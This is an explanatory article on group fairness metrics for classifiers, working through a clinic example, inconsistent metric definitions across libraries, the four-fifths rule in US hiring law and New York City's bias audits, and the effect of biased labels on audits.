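# Group fairness metrics for classifiers and what they leave out

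## How the metrics are calculated

Group fairness metrics compare how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, treats different demographic groups. An auditor divides people by a protected attribute, such as sex, ethnicity or age, then calculates a rate for each group and compares the rates. The rate may be the share of applicants who get a loan, or the share of healthy people a screening program wrongly marks as ill. A large difference between groups is a reason to look more closely at the system.

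*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) reports that more than twenty definitions of fairness had been proposed in the preceding few years, and *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) mentions one software toolkit that advertises over 71 measures of bias. Nearly all the group metrics in common use, however, are calculated from the same four counts. They are also averages. A single wrong decision may be a random mistake, but averaging over a group reveals systematic patterns (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021). A group average doesn't show whether two similar people got the same result, which is the concern of individual fairness.

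### Scores, thresholds and labels

A binary classifier sorts cases into two categories, positive and negative. Suppose a clinic invites patients to send in photographs of moles, and an image classifier sorts the photographs into those that call for a specialist's appointment (positive) and those that do not (negative). The classifier first computes a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the photograph resembles the worrying moles in its training images. The clinic sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and every patient whose photograph scores above it gets an appointment.

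The word "positive" only names the category that the classifier looks for. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives the examples of a student who passes a test and a parolee who commits a new crime, both of whom count as positives. At the clinic, a positive label benefits a patient who has skin cancer, but a patient who doesn't have it loses a morning and may have an unnecessary biopsy.

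Moving the threshold changes almost every figure in this section. If the clinic lowers it to 0.3, the classifier flags more of the patients who need a specialist and also more of those who do not. A fairness result therefore describes a classifier at one threshold. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020), a study of classifiers that detect attributes in images of faces, reports that the gap between groups in missed positives fluctuated with the threshold, so it adds a measure that compares the groups' whole distributions of scores and needs no threshold.

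### Four counts and the rates they give

To check the classifier, the clinic needs a true label for each patient, which records whether that patient did need a specialist. Setting the classifier's label against the true label gives four possible outcomes, and the table that holds them is the confusion matrix:

- A **true positive** is a patient who needed a specialist and got an appointment.
- A **false negative** needed one and got none.
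- A **false positive** got an appointment without needing it.
- A **true negative** neither needed an appointment nor got one.

Suppose the clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B. In group A, 500 patients need a specialist, and in group B, 200 do. In both groups, the classifier refers 80% of the patients who need a specialist and 10% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
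| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 50 | 80 |
| True negatives | 450 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Five rates come out of this table. Write TP, FN, FP and TN for the four counts.

- The **base rate** is the share of a group whose true label is positive, (TP + FN) ÷ total. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and it describes the patients, whatever the classifier does.
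- The **selection rate** is the share that the classifier labels positive, rightly or wrongly, (TP + FP) ÷ total. It is 45% in A and 24% in B.
- The **true positive rate (TPR)** is the share of people with a positive true label whom the classifier labels positive, TP ÷ (TP + FN). It is 80% in both groups.
- The **false positive rate (FPR)** is the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier wrongly labels positive, FP ÷ (FP + TN). It is 10% in both.
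- **Precision** is the share of positive labels that are correct, TP ÷ (TP + FP). It is 400 out of 450 in A, or 89%, and 160 out of 240 in B, or 67%.

People often confuse the last two rates, which have different denominators. Group B's 80 false positives make up 10% of the 800 patients who did not need a specialist and 33% of the 240 patients the classifier referred.

### The metrics and the complaints behind them

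In the formulas below, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the classifier's label and G is the group. Both labels are 1 for positive and 0 for negative, so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that a member of group A receives a positive label. Hertweck and Heitz point out that the metrics differ mainly in whether they compare everyone in the two groups, only people with the same true label, or only people who received the same decision. That choice also determines what kind of complaint a gap between the groups can support.

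The **statistical parity difference** is one group's selection rate minus the other's:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) = 0.45 − 0.24 = 0.21

A value of zero means parity, and here the gap is 21 percentage points. The calculation needs no true labels, so an auditor can run it on any system with recorded decisions. The complaint is that people in group B get appointments less often than people in group A. Hertweck and Heitz report the usual argument for accepting that complaint as it stands, which is that if decisions rest on differences produced by injustice, they should not pass those differences on. They add the condition, from later work, that equalising the rates must not harm the group it is meant to help. Equalising them at the clinic easily could harm that group, because a perfect classifier would refer 50% of group A and 20% of group B. That is a gap of 30 points, so this imperfect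 classifier comes closer to parity than a perfect one would.

Dividing the two selection rates instead of subtracting them gives the **disparate impact ratio**, with the disadvantaged group on top:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = 0.24 ÷ 0.45 = 0.53

A value of 1 now means parity. Like the previous metric, this one needs no true labels, and it expresses the same disparity as a proportion. A member of group B is about half as likely to get an appointment. The name and the convention of treating 0.8 as the passing threshold both come from American employment law, where disparate impact is a broader concept than this ratio.

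**Equal opportunity** is the condition that the TPR is the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

If the true positive rate (TPR) differs between two groups, patients who need a specialist are referred more often in one group than in the other, and a patient turned away in the group with the lower rate can complain. The clinic's TPR gap is zero, so nobody there has grounds for this complaint. To calculate the gap, the auditor needs true labels for everyone, including the people the classifier turned down. These labels can be hard to get, and a clinic that never examines the patients it rejects cannot count its false negatives.

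The **FPR gap** makes the same comparison among people whose true label is negative:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B) = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

Comparing false positive rates across groups also requires true labels for everyone. When a positive label brings a burden, the complaint is that innocent or healthy people in one group bear it more often. When the label brings a benefit, the complaint is that people in one group wrongly receive it less often. Verma and Rubin trained a credit classifier that wrongly gave a good rating to 70% of married or divorced men with bad credit and 55% of such women. The women could object that they were less likely to benefit from an error.

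Philosophers and engineers disagree about how much an FPR gap proves. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that people mistakenly hear "higher false positive rate" as "higher risk of error for me". A classifier that applies a stricter threshold to one group does expose its members to a greater risk of error, but a difference in base rates can produce an FPR gap without any such increase in risk. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide for the open-source library Fairlearn, defends attention to false positives on the ground that wrong labels harm some groups more than others, for instance where a program predicts reoffending in communities that already suffer most from such predictions. The two positions are partly compatible, because a gap can matter for its consequences even if it is poor evidence of a biased procedure.

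**Equalised odds** joins the last two conditions, so that both TPR and FPR must match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Checking for equalised odds requires true labels for everyone. The metric addresses the complaint that two people with the same true label had different chances of a positive prediction because of their group. The clinic's classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly.

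**Predictive parity** is the condition that a positive label is correct equally often in every group, or in other words that precision is equal:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The clinic's classifier fails predictive parity because, among the patients it selects, 89% from group A need the appointment, compared with 67% from group B. Patients in group B can complain that a positive label is less reliable for them, and that doctors may learn to take their group's referrals less seriously. To calculate this metric, an auditor needs true labels only for the people the classifier selected. Institutions often have these labels; a bank, for example, finds out which of its borrowers repay.

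| Metric | Calculation | Result | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 45% − 24% | 21 points | None |
| Disparate impact ratio | 24% ÷ 45% | 0.53 | None |
| Equal opportunity (TPR gap) | 80% − 80% | 0, holds | Everyone's |
| FPR gap | 10% − 10% | 0 | Everyone's |
| Equalised odds | Both gaps together | Holds | Everyone's |
| Predictive parity | 89% against 67% | Fails by 22 points | Those of selected people |

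### Where the 21 points come from

The classifier works equally well on both groups, by one reasonable standard, and still refers them at very different rates. A short identity accounts for this. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, start from the fact that every selected person is either a true positive or a false positive:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

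For group A this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and for group B 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and rearranging splits the parity difference into a TPR part, an FPR part and a base-rate part:

parity difference = base rate of A × TPR gap + (1 − base rate of A) × FPR gap + base-rate gap × (TPR of B − FPR of B)

At the clinic, the first two terms are zero because both gaps are zero. The third is 0.30 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21, so the difference in base rates accounts for all 21 points. The same difference lowers precision in group B, because that group has fewer real cases to detect and more healthy people who could be flagged by mistake. When base rates differ and the classifier is imperfect, such conflicts between metrics are almost unavoidable, as the proofs in the criminal risk score case show.

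The calculations cannot show whether the base rates are right. If the "true" labels come from old medical records, and doctors used to overlook skin cancer in group B, then some of the 800 apparent negatives in that group had undiagnosed cancer. The classifier would satisfy equalised odds when measured against the records, but not when measured against who actually had cancer. Fairlearn gives this as the main caveat for every metric that relies on true labels, since the metric is only as reliable as the labels.

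An auditor also can't infer one gap from another. Rivas and Frank proved that a parity difference of zero is compatible with any TPR gap, from 100 points in one group's favour to 100 points in the other's. They also saw the TPR gap reverse in practice, in a small neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. At first, the network's selection rate was 18.3 points higher for men than for women, and its TPR was 8.7 points higher for men. Retraining with a limit on the parity gap reduced the selection gap to 10.0 points, but the TPR became 8.7 points higher for women. These figures are averages over three runs, and the TPR gap varied considerably between runs, but it also changed direction for a simpler model.

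Audits of real classifiers seldom find a gap of exactly zero, so the auditor has to decide how small a gap counts as none. For the credit classifier, Verma and Rubin found selection rates of 81% for men and 75% for women, a TPR of 86% for both, and precision of 73% for men and 74% for women. They concluded that the classifier failed statistical parity but satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity. Many auditors would have passed it on statistical parity too, because they accept a ratio of selection rates above 0.8, and here the ratio is 0.93 (75% divided by 81%). Verma and Rubin also accepted as minor a 3-point gap between men and women with similar credit histories and other relevant attributes, which a stricter auditor might have counted as a failure.

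### Squeezing two gaps into one number

Equalised odds involves two gaps, but people who compare many models usually want one figure, and how they combine the gaps can change the verdict. For example, the clinic's classifier could get worse in two steps. In the first, its TPR in group B falls from 80% to 60%, so it misses twice as many of the patients there who need a specialist. In the second, its FPR in group B also rises from 10% to 30%. Group A's results don't change. The table gives the gaps as A minus B, in percentage points.

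| | Original | TPR in B falls to 60% | FPR in B also rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| FPR gap | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Larger of the two gaps | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean of the two, ignoring signs | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Average odds difference, keeping signs | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Statistical parity difference | 21 | 25 | 9 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Precision in group B | 67% | 60% | 33% |

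After the first step, the larger gap is 20 points and the mean gap is 10. Published papers commonly report either one as equalised odds. For classifiers that decide whether a face is smiling, *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) reports the largest gap and *AIM-Fair* (2025) reports an average. *FairLRF* (2025) adds the TPR gap to the FPR gap, which gives 20 after the first step and 40 after the second. The three papers' scores therefore measure different quantities. *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021) recommends looking at both the largest gap and the average when a classifier has many categories, since an average can hide one badly treated category and the largest gap reflects only the worst one. Fairlearn returns the larger gap by default and the mean on request.

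The "average odds difference" performs much worse. AIF360, an open-source toolkit developed at IBM, defines it as the average of the signed differences in FPR and TPR. After the second fault, the classifier misses more sick people in group B and also refers more healthy ones. The TPR gap of +20 and the FPR gap of −20 cancel, so the average odds difference falls from 10 to zero, even though the classifier has become worse. The two metrics that ignore true labels also improved, because the needless referrals raised group B's referral rate and brought the disparate impact ratio to 0.80. Fairlearn's guide quotes a similar textbook case, in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other.

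AIF360 also offers a version that averages the absolute values, which would give 20 here. In a public review of a code change, Fairlearn's maintainers noticed the cancellation in the signed version. It surprised one of them, because the reason for separating FPR from TPR is to keep one from masking the other. The maintainers chose to average absolute values in their own library.

The problem also appears in the documentation of another library, Holistic AI, where the example for *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* applies the signed formula to ten people. The classifier labels all four members of the first group correctly. In the second group, it misses one of three positives and wrongly selects all three negatives. The TPR gap is +33 points and the FPR gap is −100, so the result is −0.33. Under the stated interpretation, this means bias against the first group, even though that group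 has no errors. That reading makes sense only if a false positive benefits the person selected. The same page calls any value between −0.1 and 0.1 acceptable, so the clinic classifier that was damaged twice would pass.

### Ratio or difference

Comparing two groups' error rates by subtraction and by division can also lead to opposite conclusions. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that wrongly marks 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference is one percentage point, which looks negligible, but the ratio is 0.5, so Black defendants are wrongly marked at twice the rate of white defendants. When Yeh and colleagues asked five sets of authors why they had used differences, all five answered that earlier papers had done so.

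They prefer the ratio, unless there is an application-specific reason not to use it, because a cap on the relative gap also caps the absolute gap. The relative gap is one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, which equals the absolute difference divided by the larger rate. Since no rate exceeds 1, the relative gap is never smaller than the absolute one. When both rates are close to zero, the absolute gap is tiny whatever the ratio is, so a cap on the absolute gap may not limit the relative gap.

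The ratio has its own weakness, though, because it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The clinic refers 24% of group B and 45% of group A, and turns away 76% and 55%. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.53 for referrals and 0.72 for refusals, while the difference is 21 points for both. The case for the ratio is strong for rare errors with serious consequences, but for selection rates in the middle of the range, an auditor who reports only a ratio has made a choice that readers cannot see. Yeh and colleagues advise anyone who uses the difference to report the ratio next to it, which adds one column.

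With more than two groups, the differences between pairs can be summarized by the largest difference or by the average. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, uses an invented hiring model that selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. The largest difference between any two groups is 12 percentage points, and the average over the three pairs is 8. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) defines both summaries. An average can hide how far behind the worst-off group is, while the largest difference shows it. But the largest difference is also more affected by chance, because small groups tend to produce extreme rates.

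### The same name for different quantities

Different sources sometimes use the same name for different fairness metrics, most commonly when the name is an abbreviation. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), EOD is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. In Holistic AI's user guide *Binary Classification*, EOD stands for "equality of opportunity difference" and covers only the TPR gap. If the clinic's classifier had an FPR gap of 20 points and no TPR gap, its EOD would be 20 points under the first definition and zero under the second. DEO also has more than one meaning. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* uses it for the difference in equality of opportunity, while *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification* (2022) uses it for the difference of equalised odds.

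The metrics' full names are just as ambiguous. Most sources calculate "statistical parity" as a difference, but *FairSSL* (2025) uses a ratio, so the clinic would score 0.21 or 0.53 depending on the definition. Oracle describes statistical parity as "also known as Base Rate or Disparate Impact" in the documentation for its machine-learning library, but calculates it from positive predictions divided by the total, which is the selection rate. In group A the base rate is 50% and the selection rate is 45%, and the gap is larger in most classifiers. Predictive parity has a looser and a stricter definition. Garg and colleagues, like Verma and Rubin, require only equal precision, and note that some authors also require negative labels to be correct equally often.

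The formula for "average odds" differs by one sign between AIF360 and Jurity, a library from the investment firm Fidelity. Jurity's documentation, *About Algorithmic Fairness*, reverses the order of subtraction in the TPR term, so the twice-damaged classifier scores −0.2 and its faults no longer cancel. But if a classifier's TPR and FPR were each 10 points higher for group A than for group B, the two gaps would cancel in Jurity's version and give zero, while AIF360's would be 0.1 in size. AIF360's signed average measures whether a classifier gives positive predictions more readily to one group, while Jurity's measures whether it is better at telling positives from negatives in one group. Because gaps can cancel in both versions, neither is a test of equalised odds.

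*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) defines equalised odds correctly but, for simplicity, measures it by the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' overall accuracies. The clinic's classifier classifies 85% of group A and 88% of group B correctly, so this measure is 0.035, even though equalised odds holds exactly and the measure should be 0. After the first step of damage, the classifier misses 40% of the sick people in group B, and its accuracy in that group falls to 84%. The measure drops to 0.012, which wrongly suggests that the classifier has moved closer to equalised odds.

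Even within one library, the documentation and code can define a metric differently. Holistic AI's guide describes a group's "success rate" as its share of positive outcomes, but gives the formula TP ÷ (TP + FP), which is precision, and uses it to calculate disparate impact. Applying that formula to the clinic would give 67% ÷ 89%, or 0.75, instead of 0.53. The source code correctly computes the selection rate, so the error affects people who copy the formula but not those who use the software. The guide also calculates the statistical parity difference as group B's rate minus group A's, while the code subtracts B's from A's, which reverses the sign.

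Publishing each group's counts of true and false positives and negatives lets readers recompute whichever metric they want and catch mistakes. For example, Garg and colleagues illustrate their definitions with two groups of borrowers, orange and blue, and give their false positive rates as 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. Their table shows 8 false positives among 20 orange defaulters and 4 among 20 blue ones, so the two rates are swapped. In the discussion of average odds, one of Fairlearn's maintainers gave similar advice, recommending that error rates be reported separately so that any trade-off stays visible.

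## The four-fifths rule in hiring

The 0.8 threshold for the disparate impact ratio began as a rule of thumb for American employers. It has since spread to fields where employment law does not apply, mostly without the legal safeguards that accompany it in hiring.

### From Griggs to the Uniform Guidelines

The Duke Power Company in North Carolina required a high school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for certain jobs at its generating plant. Black employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the company did not intend the requirements to measure the ability to learn a particular job. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. In the 1960 census, which the Court cited, 12% of Black men and 34% of white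 men in the state had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35.

The Court ruled unanimously for the employees. Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* describes the decision as an early version of what lawyers now call disparate impact, the doctrine that a requirement can be unlawful if it disqualifies one group more often, whatever the employer intended. In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to prove. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which, according to EBSCO's guide to the case, wrote the Griggs ruling into the statute.

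In August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies set a threshold for how large a difference had to be, which Griggs had left open. The threshold appears in the *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). An employer compares the selection rate of each racial, ethnic or sex group with that of the group with the highest rate. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a rate below four-fifths of the highest generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

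### What the rule triggers and what it leaves open

A ratio below 0.8 does not establish that an employer broke the law. Under the statute, the plaintiff must first show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparity, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is lawful only if the work calls for it. An employer who proves necessity can still lose if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

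A ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear the employer. The Guidelines allow smaller differences to count when they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones to be disregarded when the numbers are small. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 0.8. If another employer hires 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, but chance could hardly explain the gap. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

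The result also depends on which decision the employer measures. The Guidelines apply the rule first to the whole selection process and only in some circumstances to its components, although the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test along the way. Measuring only the components can also miss a disparity in the whole process. If a résumé filter, a video interview and a skills test each have a ratio of 0.9, each one passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

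### Federal policy at the end of 2026

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact law since April 2025. Executive Order 14281, signed that month, aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop disparate-impact investigations. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain biases.

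On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch from within the Justice Department, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department's announcement, the central argument is that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability for unequal results. The opinion would increase the burden on plaintiffs, who, according to Ogletree Deakins, would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well.

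Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). The standard matters because employers would have a strong incentive to hire by race if they could lose on the numbers alone, but much less if they can defend a useful test by showing that it is job-related.

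The EEOC also plans to rescind its Uniform Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. The agency's published timetable scheduled the final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Ogletree Deakins cautions that these dates are only projections and that the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

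None of this repeals the 1991 statute. An employment lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not have the force of law and that private plaintiffs can still sue. Employers would still need to prove that a test is job-related, but they would lose a federal method for doing so.

State and city laws are separate, and some are moving in the other direction. Ogletree Deakins describes a growing number of jurisdictions that require bias audits of automated hiring tools or enforce their own disparate-impact standards. For example, an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

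### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies the four-fifths comparison to software. An employer who uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had the tool audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

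Gerchick and colleagues explain that for a tool that decides who moves forward, the auditor computes each category's selection rate. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of each category that scored above the median of the whole sample. A category's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest category's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

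Auditors must repeat the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, such as Hispanic women. A combined group's ratio can fall below four-fifths even when the ratios for sex and race do not. Suppose a tool screens four groups of equal size and selects 50% of white men, 45% of white women, 45% of Black men and 38% of Black women. The ratio is 0.87 for both sex and race, but 0.76 for Black women compared with white men.

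The categories come from the EEO-1, a form that larger employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the form, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026).

An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The statistical case for this is that such a category has fewer than 20 people among 1,000 applicants, so its rate would be unstable. In practice, the omitted categories are mainly Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives, so published audits often give no ratio for these groups.

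A more serious problem with the scoring rate is that few employers hire everyone above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. They also summarise earlier research in which 96% of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a report with some 30 ratios can easily contain one below 0.8.

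Missing data make many of the reassuring figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far those applicants could move a result. If a group has a applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

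Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. If another 25 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 56%, and the ratio from 0.72 to 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues found that, under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. Under the more plausible assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28% might be.

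Some audits had little connection with hiring. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions.

Enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and knew of no enforcement action by the city. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement reported at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies. City officials had reviewed the same companies and identified one case.

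### From legal test to metric

The ratio entered machine learning largely through *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015). They defined a dataset as having disparate impact if its ratio is 0.8 or less. They also connected the ratio to how well the other information about applicants predicts their group, which an auditor can test before anyone builds a classifier.

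The connection is simple. If a tool selects the two groups at different rates, its decisions are themselves a clue to who belongs to which group. Someone who guesses "majority" for every selected applicant and "minority" for every rejected one will have an average error rate across the two groups of

½ − (selection gap ÷ 2)

If a tool selects 40% of minority applicants and fails the four-fifths rule, it must select at least 50% of majority applicants. The two selection rates then differ by at least 10 points, so someone can guess an applicant's group from the tool's decision with an error of at most 45%. Therefore, if no method can guess an applicant's group from the data with an error of 45% or less, any classifier that uses those data and selects 40% of the minority must pass the rule.

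This version of disparate impact does not account for business necessity, so a lifting test for warehouse staff and a diploma requirement unrelated to the job get the same score if their selection rates are the same. Researchers also apply the cut-off outside hiring. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) uses 0.8 as a research convention for bar exams, health care and school performance, and notes that American lending law never adopted it.

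The clinic's ratio depended on whether the auditor counted referrals or refusals. In hiring, counting passes rather than rejections can hide a large disparity when nearly everyone passes. If 95% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio is 0.95, well above the 0.80 cut-off. But the check rejects 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are twice as likely to lose the job because of it. The table shows how large a disparity in rejection rates a ratio of 0.80 can hide.

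| Selection rates | Ratio | Rejection rates | Second group's risk of rejection, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 0.95 | 5% and 10% | 2.0 times |
| 95% and 76% | 0.80 | 5% and 24% | 4.8 times |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 50% and 60% | 1.2 times |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | 95% and 96% | 1.01 times |

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so it is lenient towards checks that nearly everyone passes. Comparing selection rates makes sense for a job with hundreds of applicants, because few of them are hired. When few people are rejected, as in a final background check, an auditor should report rejection rates too.

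Outside hiring, the "positive" outcome may be a bad one. In Narla's study, the bar exam model predicts who will pass, so a ratio below 0.8 indicates a disadvantage. The lending models predict who will default, so a group is disadvantaged when its ratio is above 1, and a test that only flags ratios below 0.8 will miss the harm.

### Objections to equal selection rates

Even with a well-chosen outcome, equal selection rates can coexist with unfair treatment. *Fairness through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) makes this objection to statistical parity as a definition of fairness. An employer who doesn't want to hire from a group could interview its members at the same rate as everyone else but deliberately pick unqualified ones, then cite their poor interviews as a reason to stop considering the group.

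Parity can also allow unfair hiring when no one intends it. Dwork and colleagues imagine one community that steers its most talented students into engineering and another that steers them into finance. A firm that wants talented people, but knows only the second community's habits, recruits finance students from both at equal rates. It gets the strongest candidates from the second community and overlooks them in the first. Dwork and colleagues instead propose requiring classifiers to treat similar individuals similarly.

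A tool that cannot judge applicants at all may also appear fair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, describes an "illusion of neutrality" that results from low competence. A lottery and the New York audit that used random scores are extreme cases, since random scoring gives every group an expected impact ratio of 1.

Enforcing parity can hurt the group it was supposed to help. In the hiring simulations in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), a parity constraint lowered the proportion of women among those hired, because women had the higher shortlisting rate in the training data and the constraint removed that advantage.

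Most of these objections suggest checking who is qualified, but employers often don't know, which is the best argument for parity. The labels treated as true in hiring are usually past decisions by managers, who may have been biased, or performance records, which exist only for people who got the job. Comparing selection rates doesn't use these labels, so their errors can't affect the result. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes an invented company that chooses the disparate impact ratio partly because information about candidates' fitness arrives long after the hiring decision.

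### When the labels are biased

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly biased labels can mislead an auditor. It used data from an earlier experiment on age discrimination, in which researchers sent about 40,000 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants, aged about 30, and 14% of the older ones, aged about 50 or 65, although the two groups had comparable skills.

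Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to imitate those callbacks. They then tried a common remedy, removing older applicants who got no callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. To test the result, they subtracted the false positive rate (FPR) of older applicants from that of younger ones. A false positive here is an applicant whom the classifier selects but who is labelled "no callback", so a positive gap means the errors favour younger people.

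The test labels were also discriminatory. Some younger applicants had received callbacks only because they were young, and choosing them again counted as correct. To repair the labels, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback. They then took callbacks away from younger applicants who seemed to owe them to their age and gave callbacks to older applicants who had none, until the two groups' callback rates matched. The results below are for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

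| Training data | Test labels | FPR gap, younger minus older |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 points |
| Equal callback rates | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equal callback rates | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | +1.7 points |

After the remedy, the classifier still favoured younger applicants when judged by repaired labels. For a neural network, the remaining gap was 9.5 points. Judged by the original labels, the remedy seemed to have removed the bias and even tipped it slightly towards older applicants. Training on repaired labels worked better, but it lowered a standard measure of predictive accuracy by about one percentage point.

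The measure that failed in this experiment depends on labels, which supports the reply defending parity. Because the résumés were comparable by design, an auditor could have compared the two groups' selection rates directly. However, real applicant groups aren't matched, and the repair assumes that both groups deserve the same callback rate.

That assumption is harder to defend in another test, in which the team altered the sample so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill associated with more callbacks. The neural network's gap was 11 points in favour of older applicants on the original labels and 27 points in favour of younger ones on the repaired labels. Some of those 27 points may reflect age discrimination and some the value of Spanish to employers, and the repaired labels can't separate the two.

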